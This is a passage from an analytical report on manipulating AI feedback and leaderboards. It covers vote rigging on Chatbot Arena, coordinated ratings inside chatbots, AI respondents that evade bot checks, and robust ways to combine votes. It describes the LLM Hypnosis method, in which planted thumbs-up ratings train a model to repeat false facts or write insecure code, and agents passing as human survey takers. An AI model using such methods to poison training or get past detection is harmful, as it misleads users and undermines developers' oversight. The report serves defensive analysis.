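| 2nd to 1st place | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st place | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th place | 381 | 24,000 |

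So few votes are enough because neighbouring models have close scores. A model that has won half of 20,000 battles gains about 12 points from 700 extra wins. The number of battles is much larger because the site has so many models that a given one appears in only about one in 65 battles.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can also raise a target model's rank by voting in battles that don't include it. This works because each model's Bradley-Terry score depends on the strength of its opponents. A false vote for model C over model B lowers B's score, so a target just behind B may move past it. The vote also raises C's score, which makes the target's past wins against C count for more.

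In a simulation with 20,000 added votes, this method raised targets by about 10 places on average, compared with about 4 for voting only when the target appeared. Targets rose 5 or 6 places even when they never appeared. According to the paper's abstract, hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, but these larger gains took 20,000. Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, so their figure should be compared with the right-hand column of the table. Many of their targets were also well down the leaderboard. In a more realistic test, with imperfect identification and only 25 models, the average gain was 3 to 5 places.

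In tests on about 100,000 Arena votes, Fleisig and colleagues found that many models could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000 strategic votes, which is less than 2% of the total. They also found that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the total, so larger leaderboards are harder to manipulate. On a leaderboard with 5 million votes, 2% would be 100,000 votes. Arena's rankings for code and search are closer in size to the data they used. For ethical reasons, they didn't try this on the live site.

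### Honest votes and extra models

An attacker can raise a model's rank with honest votes. Fleisig and colleagues also simulated people who chose prompts that suited the target model and then voted for the better answer. Reka Core, for example, rose from 33rd to 18th place when the researchers added battles in Hungarian. Checks on individual votes would find nothing wrong, because each vote is sincere.

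The size of that effect is doubtful. The researchers picked each model's best language from about 40, accepted languages with as few as 20 battles, and then added copies of existing results. A model may have looked strong in one of those languages by luck, just as one of 27 equally good variants gets a lucky score. Adding new prompts in that language instead of copied results would probably help the model less.

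Adding copies of models that a target model tends to beat can also raise the target's rank. One model rose from 19th to 4th place after ten copies of a suitable opponent were added. The method works because some models do better against particular opponents than their scores predict. If a single score fully described each model, extra opponents would make no systematic difference. Arena's rules make the method difficult in practice, since the leaderboard lists only publicly available models from their original developers.

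### When one vote in ten is bad

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) compares the effects of hostile and careless votes on the rankings of three fairly weak models, using 55,000 Arena votes. When 10% of the votes came from people who always backed the target model, the three models rose by 4, 7 and 9 places. When 10% of the votes were random, one model rose 5 places, another fell 5 and the third did not move.

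Hostile votes push a model in one direction, while random votes pull all win rates towards 50%. If 10% of votes are random, a model that would otherwise win 70% of its battles wins 68%. This narrows the gaps between models but doesn't favour any of them, so the changes of 5 places were mostly due to chance among closely ranked models. One of the three models fell 2 places with 5% random votes and rose 5 places with 10%. More votes would reduce this kind of error but not the effect of a steady 10% of hostile votes.

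Nobody knows what share of Arena's real votes is careless, and it would be hard to find out. Zhao and colleagues had four computer science students rate answers to open-ended questions with clear guidelines and unlimited time, but the students' ratings agreed very little. A site that discarded unusual votes would therefore lose many honest opinions.

### What defences add to the cost

The cost of an attack is roughly

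cost = identifying the model + accounts × price per account + battles × price per battle

Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate the first term in the attacker's cost at about $440. Without defences, an attacker would pay little else. Arena has always had some defences, such as bot detection, and it worked with the researchers to add more.

Requiring users to log in adds a cost for each account an attacker uses, and rate limits determine how many accounts the attacker needs. With a limit of 100 battles per account, the 206,000 battles in the table would take 2,060 accounts. Bot checks such as CAPTCHAs add a small cost per battle, since attackers can pay services to solve them.

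A leaderboard could make attacks far more expensive by not counting votes on repeated prompts. The researchers estimate that preparing each new prompt and its classifier costs about $2.20. Moving from second to first place would then cost around $100,000, and from fifth to first about $450,000. Those sums would stop a hobbyist but not a large AI company. A model's own developer would also pay less, because it can recognise its model's answers more easily than an outsider.

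In October 2024 Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that got past the bot checks on the live Arena site, submitted 100 prompts and voted on the answers. It voted only for ties to avoid distorting the rankings. About a fifth of the answers came from two Yi-Lightning models that went public two days later. Arena apparently shows new models more often so that they collect votes quickly, so someone promoting a new model would encounter it far more often than once every 65 battles.

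Arena can also look for people whose votes differ from everyone else's. In simulations, this exposes an attacker who votes at random in battles without the target model, but not one who follows the public ranking in those battles. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered scores so that Arena can detect attackers whose votes follow them, but honest readers would also see a less accurate leaderboard.

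Min and colleagues tried filtering out votes that went against a strong favourite, but their attack still raised a model by at least 6 places. The filter would also distort honest results, because if a model fairly wins 80% of its battles against a weaker one, the filter would remove all of its losses to that model.

Requiring a login has a different cost. People who value anonymity may leave or ask different questions, which changes whose preferences the leaderboard measures.

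### Has anyone rigged the rankings?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of outsiders successfully rigging Arena's live rankings. In January 2025 Arena said it knew of no attempts. This is only modest reassurance, because the statement is almost two years old and the rankings have become more valuable since then. A careful attack would also look like ordinary voting, and outside researchers can't search for one properly because Arena releases only part of its data, after removing suspicious votes.

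The documented problems involve developers, who have had less need to break the rules because private testing was allowed and could raise their models' scores without any false votes.

Prediction markets that settle on Arena's rankings could give other people a motive to manipulate the leaderboard, though a motive isn't evidence that anyone has done so. A bettor would only need the chosen model to rank first when the bet settles. The attack would be profitable if the winnings exceeded its cost, so a market with small stakes is little threat to a leaderboard that costs $100,000 to move. The risk is greatest when two models are almost tied near the settlement date, because a few votes could then change their order.

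### Two votes out of 57,477

A ranking can be fragile even if every voter is honest. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they would have to remove to change first place. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly.

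| Data | Votes removed to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The Chatbot Arena data are old, and the two leaders were preview versions of GPT-4. In both removed votes, the second-placed version lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have an unusually large effect because, in a Bradley-Terry fit, a vote's pull on a model's score is the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. Losing to an equal opponent has a pull of 0.5, and losing to one the model should beat 95% of the time has a pull of 0.95.

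The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* quotes Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, who says that if first place depends on two or three votes, one can't assume that the leader will consistently outperform the others in use. She is right, but the result doesn't mean that the whole ranking is arbitrary. The researchers chose the two most damaging votes out of 57,477, and removing two at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. Removing two votes also wouldn't have lifted the 43rd model to first place. The two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, so they would be hard to rank reliably by any method.

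Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. Expert judges can't fully explain the difference, since the ranking was also fairly robust with an AI judge. MT-bench compared only six models, and its top two, GPT-4 and Claude v1, were probably further apart. A leaderboard with many similar models will have near-ties however good its voters are.

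Arena also publishes ranks that account for the margin of error, so models with overlapping ranges can share a place. These ranks are a better guide than the exact order, although the researchers found that removing a few votes could sometimes make a model lose sole first place in them too. For someone choosing a chatbot, the size of the gap matters more than the rank. If two models are 5 points apart, Arena's voters should prefer the higher one 50.7% of the time, so a difference in price or speed is a better reason to choose between them.

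## Coordinated users and automated accounts inside products

A chatbot's internal ratings are easier to corrupt than votes on Arena. The attacker already knows which model wrote the answer, and few ordinary users rate anything, so there are few honest ratings to outvote.

In the million-conversation example, users gave 8,000 thumbs-up and 8,000 thumbs-down. If a group adds 2,000 false thumbs-down, the positive share falls from 50% to 44% (8,000 out of 18,000), although the group accounts for only 0.2% of conversations. If every user gave feedback, the score would start at 80% and the same 2,000 ratings would lower it by less than 0.2 points. In general,

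drop in score = p × a / (f + a)

where p is the positive share before the attack, f is the response rate, and a is the number of planted ratings divided by the number of conversations. At a response rate of 0.6%, which Nam and colleagues found among Google's programmers, the same attack would cut a 50% score by 12.5 points.

The score for a narrow topic is even easier to manipulate. If tax questions make up 1% of conversations and receive 160 ratings, one determined person could lower the share of positive ratings from 50% to 33% by adding 80 false thumbs-down.

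Correcting for response rates doesn't help. A developer who knows that dissatisfied users are four times as likely to respond would treat the planted ratings as honest complaints and conclude that true quality had fallen from 80% to 76%.

### Four sources

Feedback that distorts a score can come from a paid or hostile campaign, from sincere users acting together, from automated accounts, or from AI agents that people use for everyday tasks. These sources can overlap, since a paid campaign may use automated accounts.

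Paid review campaigns are an established business in online shopping. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes sellers who use sites such as Facebook to offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews, and specialised websites that organise people or bots to write them. Trustpilot says that more than one in ten reviews it received last year were fake (NewsIreland.EU, *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews*, 2026). A company could buy similar help to praise its own AI product or attack a rival's. There appears to be no publicly documented case involving the thumbs buttons inside a chatbot, but outsiders would have no way to see one.

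Sincere users sometimes act together, for example by all leaving one-star reviews on the same day because a company has removed a feature they relied on. Whether this is manipulation depends on whether they are reporting an experience or trying to move the score, and many people do both. Wirzburger (2026) argues in *What Review Bombing Tells Us About the Future of Dissent* that a company's conduct is part of what some customers are judging, so review sites are too quick to treat political protest as abuse.

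Automated accounts let one person pose as many people. *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies* (Sarwar, 2026) reports that researchers found what they call the first documented instance of large-scale bot interference in a formal public health consultation.

AI agents can distort feedback without anyone intending it. If a customer tells an agent to get a refund from a shop's chatbot and the agent rephrases the request five times, the shop's logs will look like those of a frustrated person. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* warns that current agents can navigate websites and submit forms in ways indistinguishable from a real person's. If people retry in 10% of conversations and agents in 40%, the overall retry rate rises from 10% to 11.5% once agents account for 5% of conversations, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. It is unclear how common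 this already is.

### Two cases of suspected sabotage

In March 2016, Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and in less than a day it was posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft said a "coordinated attack" had exploited a specific vulnerability, but The Next Web (2016) noted that the company didn't say what the vulnerability was.

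Some of what Tay posted was not learned. CNN (2016) reports that users could tell the bot to repeat whatever they typed, while others tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements. Many people clearly tried to provoke Tay, but Microsoft is the main source for the claim that they coordinated. The case is also a poor guide to ratings, since Tay's users supplied text rather than judging it.

The evidence of sabotage is weaker in the Google Translate case. In June 2019, during mass protests in Hong Kong, users noticed that the service translated "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China" into Chinese with "happy" in place of "sad". Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that the news agency AFP reproduced the error, then got a correct translation an hour later. Many people suspected that someone had planted false corrections, since users can suggest better translations. Google said that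 automatic systems sometimes make unintentional mistakes, such as turning a negative into a positive.

In the comments on Language Log's *Google Translate sabotage* (2019), the linguist Mark Liberman suggested that the error came from translation systems' ordinary tendency to favour word sequences that are common in the target language, sometimes at the expense of the original meaning. AFP also got the error with some other combinations of countries and territories, which slightly favours this explanation, because a saboteur would have had little reason to plant errors there. But a system that learns from corrections might also spread a planted correction to similar sentences, so sabotage remains possible, though nobody has shown that it happened.

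### One-star reviews of ChatGPT

On 28 February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal to supply its models to the US military, hours after talks between the government and Anthropic had broken down. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) tracked the response in Apple's App Store. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775% that day, doubled on Sunday and rose by another 480% on Monday, to more than 5,000. These increases imply that the app received only about 50 on Friday, so the daily number grew about a hundredfold in three days.

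The reviewers were judging the company, since ChatGPT's answers had presumably not become much worse over a weekend. Many seem to have been sincere, as US uninstalls of the app also rose by 295% on the Saturday. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users even a year earlier, so 5,000 reviews came from at most one user in 100,000. By Lee's figures, the number of daily US users was only 2% lower than a week before.

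A boycott movement called QuitGPT was urging people to leave ChatGPT at the time. According to Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, it claimed more than 1.5 million participants, including people who had only shared its messages. There is no public evidence that the boycott's organisers arranged the reviews. Thousands of people who read the same news could have reacted separately.

A hostile campaign to lower a product's rating can also raise its other metrics. Fortune (2020) reported that opponents had left more than 103,000 one-star reviews of Donald Trump's campaign app, which brought its average down to 1.2 stars. They had to download the app to review it, so it climbed the download rankings.

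### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and the company restored the model within days. The protest was clearly coordinated, since users organised it in public. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) classified 11% of the interpretable posts as collective action, such as circulating petitions.

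Fewer people protested than the number of posts suggests. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts made by 381 accounts over nine days in August. Wu's collection, which runs to March 2026, has 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each. Lai warns that the people who posted may not represent those who experienced the change but did not post.

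Their posts still show that thousands of people cared about the model, and often why. Wu found that, among posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or their relationship with the model and 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers.

We can't tell from the posts how many users agreed. Suppose 1% of users badly want an old model back and the other 99% mildly prefer the new one. If the 1% are 200 times as likely to post, two-thirds of the posts will demand the old model's return. OpenAI seems to have understood this, since it attributed the model's return to feedback from "a subset" of paying users (OpenAI, 2026). Restoring the model may still have been right. A change that slightly pleases 99% of users and badly hurts 1% can be a bad one, and counting opinions can't determine whether it is.

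### When votes also train the model

False ratings do more lasting damage if the developer trains on them. Although users can rate only what the model itself has written, they can influence what it writes through their prompts. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user with no special access could exploit this to plant false information that other users would then receive.

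The attacker asks questions that lead the model to make a false statement in some replies and an accurate one in others, then gives the false replies a thumbs-up. Training on these ratings makes the model more likely to make the false statement, including when other users ask ordinary questions about the subject.

The researchers tested this on Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, using KTO, a training method that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They mixed the planted ratings with ordinary ones from a public dataset. After training, they gave the model questions with one accurate and one false answer, and counted how often it assigned the false answer a higher probability.

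| What the attacker planted | Planted ratings | Ordinary ratings | False answer preferred before | False answer preferred after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about things that don't exist | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure computer code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

A few hundred votes were enough for the invented facts. The researchers planted 2,000 votes for the code, which skipped a check that protects data from interception, but write that a few hundred are enough to shift a model's behaviour. The model's score on a short general knowledge test stayed at about 60% throughout the financial news runs, so a developer relying on such tests would not have noticed anything wrong.

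Ordinary ratings gave little protection. Using five times as many cut the planted share from a third to a ninth or less, but the false news still won in 73% of cases. Honest ratings on any subject dilute false ones on a dashboard, but in training, ratings of wedding speeches do little to correct a false claim about unemployment. Protection therefore probably depends on how many honest users rate answers on the same subject, which the experiment didn't measure. Its ordinary ratings came from data already used to train Zephyr, and Hilel and colleagues expected them to have little effect on the model.

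The false information appeared much less often when the model had to answer in its own words. A later poster by Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues reports that the model gave the invented facts in 11% of free-form answers and the false news in 8%, compared with 65% and 87% on the two-option questions. The 87% figure therefore doesn't mean that 87% of users would see the false news, though even an 8% chance of a false report about the stock market could do harm if millions of people ask.

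According to the 2026 workshop version of *LLM Hypnosis*, the attack works not only with KTO but also with DPO, a common method that learns from pairs of answers. The poster reports that GPT-5, a far larger model, produced the attacker's text 43% of the time when prompted to. This tests only whether an attacker can get the model to produce text to vote for, not whether training on those votes would change the model, because outsiders can't retrain GPT-5 on them.

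Nobody outside the companies knows whether the attack would work on a commercial chatbot. Developers may already filter out suspicious ratings, as Hilel and colleagues acknowledge, or they may give user ratings little weight or use them only to train a reward model. The researchers contacted major providers about the problem. There appears to be no public report of anyone using the method on a real product.

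### Bursts of ratings

Planted feedback often arrives all at once. If the million conversations take place over a month, the developer normally receives about 11 thumbs-down an hour, so 2,000 in one hour would be obvious. An attacker who spread the 2,000 over the month would add 67 a day to the usual 267. That increase is about four times the typical chance variation in the daily count, so the developer would still notice it, but it would look like a decline in quality.

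Real users also act in bursts. #Keep4o posts peaked when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, and again when it retired the model in February 2026. A filter tuned to catch sudden bursts would have flagged those posts, along with the one-star reviews of ChatGPT.

Deleting a burst of feedback can be worse than leaving it in. Suppose a filter removes 90% of any sudden wave. If an attack adds 2,000 false thumbs-down and lowers the score from 50% to 44%, the filter brings it back to 49%. But if a faulty update prompts 2,000 real users to complain at once, the filter also raises the score to 49% and hides the failure. User feedback helped OpenAI recognise the flattering GPT-4o update within days, and an aggressive filter might have discarded some of that feedback. It is safer to set a burst aside, report the score with and without it, and read a sample of the conversations.

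### Accounts that behave alike

A developer can also look for accounts that resemble one another too closely. In February 2026, players noticed that the farming game *Starsand Island* had received many glowing reviews on Steam, an online games shop, within half an hour. PC Gamer's *'Please let us focus on making our game in peace'* (2026) reports that one player listed about 100 suspicious accounts. Many had the same recently played games and three to five hours of playing time, and some of the reviews seemed AI-written.

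The game's developer denied responsibility and wondered whether someone was trying to discredit it with fake praise. Nobody has established who was behind the accounts. Even strong evidence that accounts are linked doesn't show who controls them. If a site automatically punished whoever benefited, rivals would have a reason to buy fake praise for one another.

Similarity is harder to judge inside a chatbot, where two users rarely see the same answer. The developer can compare when the accounts were created, when they vote, what they ask and how they word it. Hundreds of similar prompts about an obscure subject, all followed by a thumbs-up for the same claim, would deserve attention before the developer trains on any of that feedback. But sincere protesters also share wording, timing and opinions, often because they copy a template from one another.

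### Votes that ignore the answer

Honest thumbs-down tend to fall on bad answers. A campaign that votes against every answer, good or bad, weakens that link, and a developer can measure by how much. Suppose an AI judge normally finds fault with 70% of the answers that get a thumbs-down and 22% of answers in general. After 2,000 planted votes on ordinary answers, the judge finds fault with only 60.4% of the answers that get a thumbs-down. The planted share is then

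(usual rate − new rate) / (usual rate − rate for all answers) = (70 − 60.4) / (70 − 22) = 20%

which is correct, since 2,000 of the 10,000 thumbs-down are false. The developer doesn't need to know which ones.

Attackers can evade this method by voting only against answers that really are bad. A new version with subtler mistakes would also produce the same pattern as an attack if the judge missed them. Nor can the method separate liars from sincere protesters. Someone who gives every answer a thumbs-down because of a military contract is expressing a real opinion, but not about the answers. When measuring answer quality, the developer can reasonably exclude both groups' votes, provided somebody still reads the protest.

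### Comparison with an invited sample

The most reliable check is to ask users about randomly chosen conversations. Campaigners can't volunteer for such a sample, so they have no more influence than their share of traffic. If 2,000 of a million conversations are planted, a random sample of 2,500 will contain about five of them.

If the dashboard falls from 50% to 44% and the invited users are as satisfied as before, the developer knows that the fall comes from a change in who rated or why, not in quality. The sample has to be fairly large, because a dashboard fall of this size corresponds to a drop in true quality of only about 4 points. With 600 answers before and 600 after, chance alone would typically shift the difference by 2.3 points, too much for a clear verdict. With 2,500 answers each time, chance would typically shift it by 1.1 points.

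Campaigners who receive an invitation may be more eager to answer than other invitees, so the developer should also follow up with people who don't respond. A bigger worry is that some answers may be automated.

### Can AI pass as a human respondent?

Surveys have long included questions meant to catch bots and careless respondents, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. It used OpenAI's o4-mini and a general prompt of about 500 words. Software gave it an age, income and education, kept a record of its earlier answers, and typed its responses one key at a time with plausible mistakes. On a question where humans were supposed to type 17 and AI models the first digits of pi, it always typed 17.

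A few such respondents can change a close result. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that 10 to 52 fake answers, at five cents each, would have reversed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. So few would be enough only because the polls were nearly tied, as comparisons between two versions of a chatbot often are.

Westwood concluded that most detection methods were obsolete, but later evidence is more encouraging. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some tests were useless because the agents passed them or because more than 16% of the real people failed. Five worked well, and the best one used typing behavior, including speed, rhythm and pasting. It flagged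 no real people and caught every agent that worked without human help, except one whose designer knew the tests.

Using all five tests, Zhang and colleagues flagged 2.4% of the people who took the survey in person. On seven online survey platforms, the share flagged ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those flagged may have been people who looked up or pasted answers. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, so checking that an account belongs to a human doesn't show whether that person wrote the answer.

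Even a false-alarm rate of 2.4% is a problem when fakes are rare. If 1% of the accounts that rate a chatbot belong to AI agents and the tests catch them all, about 70% of the flagged accounts will still belong to humans, so banning flagged accounts would mostly punish real customers. A developer can leave flagged ratings out of an average without distorting it much, as long as satisfied and dissatisfied people are equally likely to trigger the tests.

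Chatbot developers have one advantage over survey companies because they can observe how users type their prompts. But they also face attackers with different motives. The agent that Zhang and colleagues' tests never caught took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, so anyone using it to earn the $1 fee would lose money. Someone who wants to damage a rival's product doesn't need to profit from each response, and 2,000 responses at that price would cost about $12,500.

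## Feedback systems that resist gaming and manipulation

A developer can design the feedback system so that bad ratings do little damage even if nobody notices them. Filters and bot checks, by contrast, act only after false ratings arrive, and they also catch sincere users.

The simplest design limits how much each account can affect the score. In the million-conversation example, 2,000 planted thumbs-down lowered the score from 50% to 44%. If they came from 20 accounts and the developer counted one rating per account, only 20 of them would count and the score would fall to 49.9%. The attacker would then need 2,000 accounts to lower it to 44%.

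This assumes that the 16,000 honest ratings came from 16,000 people. If 4,000 people gave four each, a cap of one rating per account discards three-quarters of them. An attacker with 2,000 accounts can then pull the score down to 33%, lower than with no cap. A cap of four ratings per account would keep every honest rating and still cut the 20 accounts' votes from 2,000 to 80.

A strict cap also gives light users as much weight as heavy ones, and the developer has to decide which of each user's ratings to count. Picking one at random is best, because the latest rating from someone who quit in anger would reflect only their worst day.

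Caps don't help much when hardly anyone has voted. One account can decide the score of an item that nobody else has rated, and Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, show that neither the mean nor the median prevents this. Their remedy starts every score at a neutral 0 and lets each voter move it by at most a fixed amount L. The score is the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + the sum of the distances between z and each vote

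On a scale from −10 to 10 with L = 0.5, a single vote of 10 gives a score of 0.5, and it takes 20 such votes to reach 10. Ten attackers can shift a score by at most 5 points. But a new feature with five users who all vote 10 will score only 2.5, so anything that few people use is slow to reach a high score.

### What an account costs

All these limits depend on how hard it is to get another account. Logins, payment and identity checks make this harder for attackers, but they also put off honest people.

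Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis that suddenly began to require a login. The requirement deterred a large share of the low-quality contributions, but most of the contributions it deterred were good. Even people who already had accounts contributed less. Clicking a thumbs button takes less effort than editing a wiki, so a login prompt may put off an even larger share of raters.

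Verifying raters can distort a score more than the attack it is meant to stop, because some real raters drop out. Suppose a system has 8,000 thumbs-up and 8,000 thumbs-down, a score of 50%, and an attacker lowers it to 44% by adding 2,000 thumbs-down. A verification step removes the planted votes, but it also puts off half the satisfied raters and a quarter of the dissatisfied ones, who are more determined to be heard. That leaves 4,000 thumbs-up and 6,000 thumbs-down, a score of 40%.

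Phone verification is cheap for manipulators to pass. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that keeping a phone-verified account costs about $3 a month, so 2,000 accounts would cost $6,000 a month. Requiring a paid subscription makes manipulation more expensive, but it excludes people who can't or won't pay, and subscribers may want different things from a chatbot than free users do. Both checks also tie ratings to an identity, which may make people less willing to rate an embarrassing conversation.

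Proof of personhood is meant to limit each human to one account without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes how it could work. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives them at most one digital credential. The person then uses cryptography to prove to a website that they hold a credential, without revealing which one. Each person has only one pseudonym on a given website, so the website can block a second account. The pseudonym is different on every website, so neither the websites nor the issuer can link the person's activity across sites.

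This would suit feedback, where the developer needs to know that 2,000 votes came from 2,000 people but doesn't need their names. However, if a website accepts credentials from three issuers, one person may be able to hold one from each. People can also rent out their credentials.

The larger obstacle is coverage. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, verifies people by scanning their irises with a device called an Orb. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* reported 18 million verified users in April 2026. Even if all of them used ChatGPT, they would make up less than 4% of the 500 million weekly users it had a year earlier. World's app is now available in more than 150 countries, but users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than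 150 Countries*. Regulators in several countries have also objected to the scans.

World now lets AI agents act on behalf of verified humans, as Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports. An agent could therefore rate an answer using a verified person's credential even if that person never read the answer.

### Mean, trimmed mean and median

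A developer can also combine votes in a way that limits the effect of extreme ones. Suppose 100 users rate a new feature from 0 to 10. Seventy give it 8 and twenty give it 6. The other ten use screen readers, which the feature breaks, and give it 1. The table shows the score under three methods for these votes, for the same votes plus 20 zeros from an attacker, and for the votes with no attack after the developer improves the feature enough that the ten screen-reader users give it 6.

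| Method | Honest ratings | With 20 false zeros | After the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.9 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| Trimmed mean, without the top and bottom 20% | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Median | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In this example, neither the attackers nor the screen-reader users affect the median, which would stay at 8 until the attackers had added 40 zeros. The trimmed mean gives some protection but, like the median, doesn't reflect the improvement. Only the mean does, and it is also the easiest to attack. A developer who uses a median should therefore look separately at groups whose problems it can hide.

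The median is useless for thumbs ratings on their own, because it can only be "up" or "down" and is the same at 51% approval as at 99%.

### Weighting people by their record

Another approach gives more weight to people whose past votes seem reliable. Hired annotators can be tested with questions that have known answers, but Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that this doesn't suit ordinary users, who bring their own questions. They propose showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If careful users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability m, then

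chance that a user picks it = 0.5 + attentiveness × (m − 0.5)

Attentiveness ranges from 0, for a user who clicks at random, to 1, for a careful user. If a careful user picks the stronger model about 70% of the time, and a random clicker about 50%, the difference is clear after 100 votes, but few users vote that often. After 10 votes, a careful user can easily have picked the stronger model only five times by chance.

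The method also can't distinguish carelessness from unusual taste. Someone who honestly prefers the weaker model, perhaps because it writes more simply, looks inattentive and loses influence. Keeping a record of each person's votes also puts their privacy at risk. *BA-DPO* (2026), which estimates the biases of individual annotators, recommends treating those estimates as personal data.

Reliability weights can fail suddenly if the developer judges raters' reliability by their agreement with the final result. Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate fact-checking notes, drops raters unless at least two-thirds of their ratings match its decisions. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings. The filter removed most bad raters while they were fairly rare. Once about 12%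 of raters consistently voted down helpful notes, they began to determine the decisions, so their votes matched and the filter kept them. As a result, no helpful notes were published.

Tournesol, a site where volunteers compare YouTube videos, gives more weight to users it trusts. Users gain trust through an email address from an organisation that controls who gets one, or when trusted users vouch for them (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022, *Solidago*). The extra weight that untrusted users receive on any video is limited to 2 votes plus a tenth of the trusted total. If trusted users have 100 votes between them, 1,000 fake accounts must share 12 votes with any honest but untrusted newcomers, whose influence almost vanishes as a result.

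### Requiring agreement across groups

Bridging methods rank items higher when people who usually disagree support them. The simplest, described in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), ranks each item by its approval rate in the group that approves of it least. Suppose group 1 makes up 80% of voters and group 2 the rest. An item approved by everyone in group 1 and no one in group 2 would have 80% approval overall but score zero.

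| Answer | Approval in group 1 | Approval in group 2 | Overall | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 82% | 30% |
| B | 65% | 60% | 64% | 60% |

Bridging ranks B above A, unlike a simple average. Group 1 can't raise A's bridging score by recruiting more supporters, so the method resists large one-sided campaigns well. But it gives every group almost a veto, so a correct answer that one group dislikes may never win.

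Community Notes infers the groups from past votes. It models each rating as

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Support that comes from only one side goes into the last term. X publishes a note when its estimated helpfulness exceeds 0.4, a threshold that is hard to reach without support from both sides. Selvam and colleagues report that by January 2025 only 7.9% of notes had the status "helpful", while 88% were waiting for more ratings.

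Many good notes are probably among those waiting. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, more than 40% of helpful notes usually went unpublished even when raters were honest. Coordinated raters could also block notes with a particular slant. Blocking every such note took about 20% of all raters, but under the least favourable conditions 5% could block nine in ten. The simulations didn't include all of X's safeguards, but the results fit the logic of bridging, since an attacker only has to withhold one side's support to stop a note.

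Attackers can also fake agreement. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, found that accounts could build voting histories that made them look like political opponents and then support the same note. Fewer than ten such ratings per note could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold, at about $30 each. These results apply to the core formula without X's other defences.

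X already had several such safeguards. It recalculates scores without the 0.1% most active raters, which also holds back some notes that depend on its keenest volunteers' ratings. It also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, though accounts posing as opponents can supply these. In response to the research, X began checking each score against ratings it had requested, because an attacker can't choose who gets asked. If X asked 1% of raters, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, and the cost per note would rise to about $3,000.

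Bridging is harder to use inside a chatbot, where usually only one person sees each answer. A developer can instead apply the idea to whole versions, requiring a new version to do at least as well as the old one among beginners, experts and speakers of each major language, though someone has to choose those groups. X uses a single scale of disagreement, so a group whose concerns don't lie along that scale gets no special protection. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses only one scale partly to avoid fitting noise.

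### Removing the reason to lie

A training method is strategyproof if nobody can get a model they like better by misreporting what they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods of training on several people's feedback are not strategyproof.

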